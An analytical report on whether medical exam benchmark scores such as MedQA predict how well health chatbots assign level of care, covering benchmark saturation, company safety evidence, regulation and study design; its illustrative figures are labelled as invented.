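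A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Nananukul and Kejriwal consider only MedQA saturated, because the best MedMCQA score is still below the experts' score. PubMedQA has a different weakness. Its best score has barely moved since 2023. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 67.5% on MedQA, scored 77.8% on PubMedQA, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Luna's 78.0%.

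Vals AI has stopped adding models to *MedQA* (2026), its public ranking of 95 models, because the benchmark is saturated. In the final version, from April 2026, the top 13 models score between 95.2% and 96.5%, and o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, ranks first. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA*, a database of answers from 13 models, also marks the benchmark as saturated. Differences in how a test is run can change a model's score by more than the gaps between the top models. Kim and Yoon cite a score of 96% for o1-preview, while Vals AI recorded 93.0% for the same model.

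A small constructed example shows why saturation matters for predicting other abilities. Suppose that each extra 10 points on MedQA goes with an extra 5 points of accuracy in level-of-care assignment, on average. Suppose also that models differ for reasons unrelated to exam knowledge, such as how cautious their training has made them, and that these reasons move each model's accuracy up or down by a standard deviation of 5 points. Comparing two models then gives:

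| MedQA scores of the two models | Expected gap in level-of-care accuracy | Chance that the higher scorer is better at level of care |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 95% | 17.5 points | 99% |
| 80% and 95% | 7.5 points | 86% |
| 95.2% and 96.5% | 0.65 points | 54% |

The link between exam scores and clinical performance is equally strong in every row. In the last row, the MedQA scores are so close that other differences between the models matter much more, and choosing the model with the higher score is little better than choosing at random. These chances assume that each model's MedQA score is exact. With real margins of error, the last one would be even closer to 50%.

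Models with similar MedQA scores can differ widely on other tests. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, compared six models that scored between 89.9% and 93.8% on MedQA. The best solved 7.6 times as many of its questions as the worst. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, were within 0.2 points of each other on MedQA, but one solved about four times as many OpenBioRQ questions as the other. MedQA has become too coarse to register these differences, though the two benchmarks may still measure related abilities.

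A harder exam would separate the leading models again. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found average scores of 78% on MedQA but only 24% on MedXpertQA, a newer set of expert-level questions. A harder exam would still rank models only by how well they answer exam questions, and Warner and colleagues warn against equating benchmark performance with clinical competence.

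Memorization could also make exam scores less predictive of clinical performance, because a remembered answer doesn't help with a new patient. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, either from memory or by guessing from distinctive options. Models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. But for every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, so memory probably doesn't account for most of the score.

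### The correlation nobody seems to have measured

No study found for this report gives both exam scores and level-of-care scores for the same recent models, so the correlation between the two seems to be unmeasured.

Two sources come close to testing whether exam scores predict clinical performance. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) lists one class of models' best accuracy as 89% on MedQA and 56% on emergency department triage, compared with 85% for triage nurses. The two best results may come from different models. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases in which a primary care doctor consults a specialist. Following the AI's recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, despite the tools' strong results on tests of medical knowledge. AI tools can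 therefore score well on exams and still give dangerous advice, but these results don't show whether higher scorers are safer than lower ones.

A rough version of the missing correlation is possible, because eight of the 12 models that Linzmayer and colleagues tested on *AcuityBench* also appear in the Vals AI ranking:

| Model | MedQA | Level of care correct, choosing a letter | Level of care correct, free text |
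|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.1% | 78.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.1% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.2% | 76.8% | 71.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.6% | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.4% | 56.2% | 66.8% |

The rank correlation with MedQA is 0.83 when the models chose a letter and 0.48 when they replied in free text. The first figure suggests that exam scores have some relation to level of care, but much of the correlation comes from the two weakest models, which are last in both columns. Among the six models that scored above 90% on MedQA, the correlation falls to 0.60 for letters and 0.03 for free text, the format that chatbot users get. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini have almost the same MedQA score, but GPT-5-mini under-triaged about 1.6 times as often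 in free text.

These figures depend heavily on which models are included. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Flash alone would raise the last correlation from 0.03 to 0.40. The two groups of researchers may also have run the models with different settings, and Vals AI lists several versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the table uses the highest-scoring one. The pattern is consistent with the constructed example, in which an exam separates weak models from strong ones but can't rank the strong ones. Eight models are too few to establish that pattern.

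A proper study would run both tests on a few dozen models under the same conditions and report separately how exam scores correlate with under-triage and with over-triage. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals also test public benchmarks against their own patient records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. A hospital with a nurse advice line could do this for level-of-care assignment.

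### The case for exam scores

Exam scores are cheap to produce. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent $60.60 to put 3,076 multiple-choice questions to 12 models. Llama 3.1 8B cost 16 cents. By contrast, *AcuityBench* required 20 emergency physicians to make more than 3,300 separate ratings before anyone could score a model.

Exam scores are also easy to reproduce and compare. MedQA has had the same questions and answer key since 2020, and scoring it doesn't require a panel of doctors or a second model as a judge. Results from different years can therefore be compared, and the best score has risen from 36.7% to about 95% in six years. No benchmark of level-of-care assignment has a similar history.

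The best argument for keeping these benchmarks is that a low score is a warning. A model that gets a third of MedQA wrong, even though the correct answer is always among the options, probably lacks knowledge that safe advice requires. This matters because hospitals and app developers often prefer small models they can run on their own computers, which keeps patient data private. The six smaller models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison scored from 67.5% to 94.0% on MedQA, so the exam still distinguishes between them. A developer could use it to rule out the weakest models before paying physicians to test the rest.

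Even a low score needs checking, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to medicine. Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test and 43.3% in the Vals AI ranking. Vals AI's version of MedQA includes questions altered to add racial stereotypes, but these are unlikely to explain a 47-point gap. The prompt or the way the software read the answers is a more likely cause. Command R+ scored 2.65%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and Vals AI notes that the model sometimes left out the letter of its answer. In their early tests, Warner and colleagues also found correct answers marked wrong because of their formatting, so they wrote a more flexible grading program. Before rejecting a model for a low score, a developer should read some of the answers that the software marked wrong.

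## Exam scores as safety evidence for health chatbots

A low exam score is a good reason to look hard at a model before building a health chatbot on it. Treating a high score as evidence that the chatbot is safe takes a longer argument:

1. The model answers exam questions correctly, so it knows medicine.
2. It knows medicine, so it gives good advice.
3. It gives good advice, so people go to the right place in time.
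4. People go to the right place in time, so the product is safe to release.

A high exam score is good evidence that a model knows medicine. Models remember some MedQA questions, but a model could hardly score 95% without knowing a lot of medicine. The score is only partial evidence that the model gives good advice, because that also requires asking for missing facts and weighing unlikely dangers, which exam questions rarely test.

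The third and fourth steps depend on factors that exam scores don't measure. The third depends partly on the user. A man with a tight chest can get correct advice and still stay at home because he stopped reading before the emergency warning. The fourth depends on how many people use the chatbot, how badly its errors hurt them and what they would have done without it. A chatbot that misses 5% of emergencies helps a group that would otherwise have missed 20%, but harms a group that would otherwise have called an ambulance.

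In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) match tests to what a system is allowed to do. At the lowest of their four levels, a model explains what an MRI scan is. At the second, it extracts a list of medications from a discharge note. At the third, it recommends whether a particular patient should have the scan, and at the fourth, it drafts the order for a clinician to approve. They consider MedQA and MedMCQA useful as quick checks for the first two levels. Triage belongs to the third level, for which they want tests of actual recommendations.

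A chatbot can move between these levels within one conversation. A woman might ask what causes migraines, which is a request for information, and then ask whether her own headache can wait until Monday. A company with evidence only for the first kind of answer can't easily stop her from asking the second question.

### What a pass means for a doctor

The same exam score is stronger evidence about a doctor than about a chatbot, because the doctor's training also produced other skills. Someone who can identify chlamydia in an exam question has normally also examined hundreds of patients, misjudged some of them and been corrected by a supervisor.

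Medical exams can leave out skills that every candidate is sure to have learned elsewhere, such as noticing that a patient is struggling to breathe. A model with the same score as a doctor may lack equivalent skills, such as asking how quickly a headache came on, so those skills need separate tests.

Even for doctors, passing an exam is not enough to work alone. For *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) worked with a Boston primary care practice where residents, doctors still in specialist training, see urgent care patients. American residents have normally passed the first two Steps of the licensing exam, but these residents could take part in the study only if a senior doctor oversaw the final plan for each visit.

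Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, compare the physician oversight in the Boston study to the supervision of a trainee. If a trainee keeps sending people home too early, a supervisor can see the pattern and correct it. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no supervisor in the conversation.

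### Babylon Health's 2018 claim

Babylon Health, a British company that offered video appointments and a symptom checker, used exam scores as evidence for its AI in June 2018. According to LondonLovesBusiness' *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors in global healthcare first* (2018), the company announced that its AI had shown it could give health advice on a par with practicing clinicians in tests that included relevant sections of the MRCGP, the final exam for British general practitioners. Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs* gives the scores as 81% for the AI and an average of 72% for doctors.

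The details are in the company's own paper. Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, used practice cases for two parts of the exam:

| Part of the exam | Cases | Correct disease in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Knowledge Test | 15 | 13 (86.7%) |
| Clinical Skills Assessment | 36 | 27 (75.0%) |

The 81% is probably the average of these two percentages. Counting all 51 cases equally gives 78%. The system earned credit if the right disease was in its top three, which is more generous than a question that allows one answer. The first result comes from only 15 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96%. Razzaki and colleagues describe the 72% as the average pass mark for the whole exam, which is different from the average mark of the doctors who took it.

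Most of these researchers worked for Babylon, but their claims were more careful than those in the announcement. They wrote that they had tested only history taking and diagnosis, and that the results did not demonstrate an ability to pass the full exam.

The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, called the comparison with candidates "dubious". The college's vice chair, Martin Marshall, said in the reply that appears in HTN's *Apps and algorithms may ‘support but will never replace’ GPs, says RCGP* (2018) that revision materials don't necessarily match the range or standard of the real exam. He accepted that an app might pass an automated knowledge test, but said the exam has three parts because general practitioners must also make evidence-based decisions and communicate well with patients and colleagues.

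The College was not neutral, having publicly accused Babylon's NHS service of "cherry-picking" patients and leaving the complex ones to other practices. Marshall also went well beyond the evidence when he predicted that no algorithm would ever do what a general practitioner does. But his objection to the exam claim doesn't depend on either point, and Babylon concedes much of it in its own paper.

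The same paper contained a direct test of triage, which was better evidence than the exam questions. Babylon's system, which was not a language model, estimated the probability of each disease, combined this with the harm the disease could do under each triage decision, and chose the decision with the least expected harm, with a penalty for over-triage. This method extends the threshold rule to six levels of care. The system also had fixed rules for red flags as a backup.

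Doctors played the patients in 100 vignettes, and the system and seven other doctors interviewed them. An independent judge set a range of acceptable levels of care for each case. The published results imply these error rates:

| | Babylon's system | Doctors, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| Within the acceptable range | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Over-triage | 7.0% | 2.6% |

The system under-triaged less than half as often as the doctors and over-triaged more than twice as often. The rates depended heavily on who set the acceptable ranges. When three of Babylon's own doctors each set them, the system's under-triage rates were 10%, 19% and 10%, still below the doctors' average each time.

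In a letter to *The Lancet*, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong argued that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse. According to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018), one of their concerns was that doctors had entered the data, but members of the public would be the real users. Babylon's chief scientist replied that the study was a pilot and that the company had not meant to claim superiority in natural settings.

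### The evidence companies give now

Exam scores were a much smaller part of the evidence companies gave for their health chatbots in 2026. OpenAI's January announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), describes testing the model on conversations "rather than relying on exam-style questions". More than 260 physicians had given feedback on the models' answers over 600,000 times, and their work shaped how urgently the chatbot encourages people to see a clinician.

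This is better evidence for a consumer product than a MedQA score would be, but the announcement gives no under-triage rate. The ChatGPT Health study, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes as the first independent safety evaluation, came out only after the launch.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) compared replies from several models with replies from physicians. The physicians responded to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses in all and found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, missed red flags or referrals less often than the older models or the physicians.

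That comparison measures one of the errors that matter most for level of care, using ordinary free-text replies. But the announcement's text doesn't give the rates, so "fewer" could mean a small improvement or a very large one.

OpenAI also monitors real conversations, where the share of health replies with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. A check for factual errors wouldn't necessarily catch under-triage. A reply could correctly say that a strained muscle often causes chest pain, and a man having a heart attack might stay at home after reading it.

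When the product opened to users across the United States in July, OpenAI reported that physicians had tested it extensively before release, including its safety when it uses a person's connected health data.

Microsoft says in *Copilot Health* that it opened a preview of its product after "thorough safety testing and evaluation". The company cites a panel of more than 250 physicians and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification covers how Microsoft builds and governs the service, not the advice it gives. The announcement includes no exam scores or triage results.

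Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* also points to MAI-DxO, a research system that beat a group of physicians on very difficult diagnostic cases. Solving a rare case is about as different from assigning a level of care as answering an exam question is. Microsoft's health lead, Dominic King, did tell Healthcare Dive that triage errors like those found in ChatGPT Health are a serious concern.

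Amazon makes the most explicit promise about level of care. It writes that if a user's symptoms call for an in-person examination, its Health AI will recommend the appropriate level of care and can book the appointment. Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* reports that Amazon's clinicians tested the system before launch on synthetic conversations that covered emergencies. The system had to match or exceed clinicians on safety-critical decisions before release. According to The Next Web (2026), other AI agents review its conversations as they happen and can pass them to a human.

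Amazon's requirement addresses the right question, but the strength of its guarantee depends on how many emergencies the synthetic conversations contained, how obvious those emergencies were and how well the clinicians did.

For Claude's health features, Anthropic reported tests of honesty, medical calculation and tasks in a simulated records system, such as ordering laboratory tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.3% on the calculations and 92.3% on the tasks. R&D World points out that both have verifiable answers, unlike decisions that depend on judgment. These two tests are better suited to evaluating a tool for hospital staff than a chatbot that tells people whether to stay at home.

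### What HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and MedHELM add

HealthBench, the benchmark that OpenAI used for ChatGPT Health, contains 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. One of its seven themes is emergency referral. GPT-4.1 scores the replies, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, its scores matched doctors' judgments about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

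This is much closer to a chatbot's real work than MedQA. The model replies in free text, it can ask questions, and physicians can write a criterion that rewards sending someone to the emergency department. The weakness is that the criteria are added together into one score. Each criterion is worth a number of points, and a reply's score is the share of the available points it earns.

In an invented example, a man reports an hour of chest tightness and sweating. The first reply is thorough but advises him to call his doctor in the morning. The second tells him in one plain sentence to call an ambulance.

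| Criterion | Points | Thorough reply | One-sentence reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends him to emergency care now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Explains the possible causes | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Asks about his medical history | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Suggests what to tell the doctor | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 20 (67%) | 14 (47%) |

The reply that could kill him scores higher. Real HealthBench criteria can also subtract points for harmful advice, which would narrow or reverse this gap, but readers still can't tell from a single total how often a model under-triages. A developer could fix this by reporting scores on the emergency care criteria separately.

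HealthBench Professional is a harder version for clinicians' work. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of its examples come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. This makes it useful for finding faults but unsuitable for estimating how common they are in everyday use.

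Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while physicians scored 43.7. The 11-point gap is another reason not to infer a chatbot's safety from its model's exam score, since the instructions and tools around a model can change what it does. OpenAI built the benchmark and ran its own models on it. It has also cited the results for the consumer version of ChatGPT, although most people don't need help with clinical documentation.

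MedHELM, from Stanford, is a suite of many medical tests. Ye and colleagues list it beside HealthBench as a way to evaluate decision support. Readers can use a suite to see that a model is good at one kind of task and poor at another, but only if they look at the separate results. An average over the whole suite would give a patient very little information about how well the model assigns level of care.

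### What people ask in consumer health benchmarks

Even a benchmark of patients' questions may contain few about level of care. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks by topic, purpose and risk. The table combines the two benchmarks of search queries and the two based on data from wearable devices.

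| Source | Questions | Where or how soon to seek care | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRedQA (forum posts) | 5,081 | 647 (12.7%) | 500 (9.8%) |
| HealthBench | 3,692 | 392 (10.6%) | 342 (9.3%) |
| Search queries | 6,663 | 90 (1.4%) | 15 (0.2%) |
| Wearable devices | 3,271 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 18,707 | 1,129 (6.0%) | 857 (4.6%) |

Overall, 72.7% of the questions were low-risk. A program automatically labeled all the wearable-data questions low-risk, but the share is still 67% without them. A model could fail every high-risk question and still answer 95.4% of all questions correctly.

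A benchmark can reasonably include a large share of low-risk questions, because an average over typical questions is a fair estimate of how useful the chatbot usually is. But estimating how often it misses an emergency requires a large number of emergency cases.

The collection also has few questions about some of the people for whom level of care is hardest to judge. Children appear in 6.4% of the questions and adults over 65 in 4.6%. Suicidal thoughts appear in 73 questions, only nine from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes HealthBench.

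Rajkomar and colleagues, all at Apple, used GPT-5.2 to sort most of the questions. Two physicians checked 80 of them and judged about 97% of the labels reasonable. The researchers claim only that these benchmarks provide little evidence about whether models do worse on the rarer kinds of question.

### Medical device law

Medical device law in the United States, the European Union and Britain does not require software to reach a set score on a medical exam. In all three, the first step is to establish what the maker intends the software to do.

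American law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only when the users are health professionals, so triage software for patients doesn't qualify. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk tools. Under its 2022 guidance on device software, these include symptom checklists that advise people when to consult a health care provider.

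The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter. It puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An outside body must assess the software, and the maker needs clinical evidence for the intended use. The EU's AI Act also lists systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. Britain's regulations, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces, date from 2002 and follow older European rules. Those rules put many symptom checkers in the lowest class, where a company declares its own product compliant.

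General chatbots are hard to place under any of these laws. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and Microsoft makes a similar statement about Copilot Health. Such disclaimers help a company argue that its product isn't a medical device, but regulators can also consider how the company advertises it. A promise to recommend the appropriate level of care sounds much more like triage than a promise to explain lab results. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area at its January launch, and gave no reason in the announcement.

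The legal answer does not change the reply someone gets when they ask a chatbot about chest pain, and the company still needs to know how often such replies are wrong.

### Tests with real patients

A prospective study follows people from the moment they use a system, which avoids the problems of invented cases. Brodeur and colleagues ran one from April to November 2025 with Google's AMIE chatbot, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro without any extra medical training. One hundred adults described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation by video call and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to end it, but no physician needed to do so.

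Eight weeks later, the researchers checked each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. Clinicians who didn't know who had written each plan found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the patients' own clinicians' plans, although the human plans were more practical and cost-effective. The study used real patients with unedited histories, so it supports the second step of the argument, from knowledge to good advice, far better than an exam score could.

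The study provides little evidence about level-of-care assignment, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. It also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or could only connect by cell phone. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and the study had no control group.

The supervising physician talked to each patient right after the chat and corrected any errors. This protected the patients, but nobody could observe what they would have done with uncorrected advice.

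A hundred conversations are also too few to rule out an uncommon danger. If a proportion *u* of all conversations needed a stop, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations would be

(1 − *u*)ⁿ

With *n* = 100, this falls to 5% when *u* is about 3%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about three dangerous conversations in every hundred.

The same formula gives the smallest test that could show a low under-triage rate with 95% confidence, assuming that the chatbot makes no mistakes at all:

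| Under-triage rate to rule out | Emergencies needed |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

If 2% of a chatbot's users were having an emergency, a study would need about 15,000 users to include 299 emergencies. A company could more easily collect several hundred emergencies from past records to measure the under-triage rate, then use a prospective study to test whether people understand and follow the advice.

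### A model safety statement

A company that had done this work could publish a short statement with its chatbot. All the figures in this example are invented.

> We tested version 4 of the chatbot with the same instructions and settings that the public gets. It replied in its own words and could ask questions. Two physicians from outside the company read each conversation and recorded the level of care that the chatbot advised. We used 2,400 cases from a nurse advice line, 600 at each level of care, including children and adults over 65. Five physicians from emergency and family medicine set the reference labels, and we report separately the cases on which they disagreed. When patients gave a full account, the chatbot under-triaged 9 of the 600 emergencies (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.8%). When patients mentioned the red flag only if asked, it under-triaged 42 (7.0%, 5.2% to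 9.3%). It over-triaged 150 of the 600 people who could have stayed at home (25.0%, 21.7% to 28.6%). We also tried to contact 5,000 users two weeks after they asked about symptoms, and reached 4,200. Three had needed emergency treatment after the chatbot advised them to wait. We do not know what happened to the other 800. We have not tested the chatbot in pregnancy or in any language except English. We will repeat these tests whenever we change the model or its instructions. The underlying model scored 95% on MedQA, and we used this score to decide which models to test.

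What these rates mean in practice depends on the real mix of users. If 2% of users had an emergency, every 100,000 conversations would include 2,000 emergencies. The chatbot would miss 30 of them if everyone gave a full account, and 140 if everyone left out the red flag. If 60% of users could safely stay at home, it would also send about 15,000 people to a clinician they didn't need. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what the same people would have done without the chatbot, which only a study with a control group could establish.

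The follow-up needs the sentence about the 800 missing users, because someone who is in the hospital or has died is less likely to answer a message. Without that sentence, a count of three emergencies among 4,200 users would look more reassuring than it is.

The exam score comes last because the company used it only to choose which models to test. If a new model scored 97%, the company would still have to repeat all the other tests before replacing the old one.
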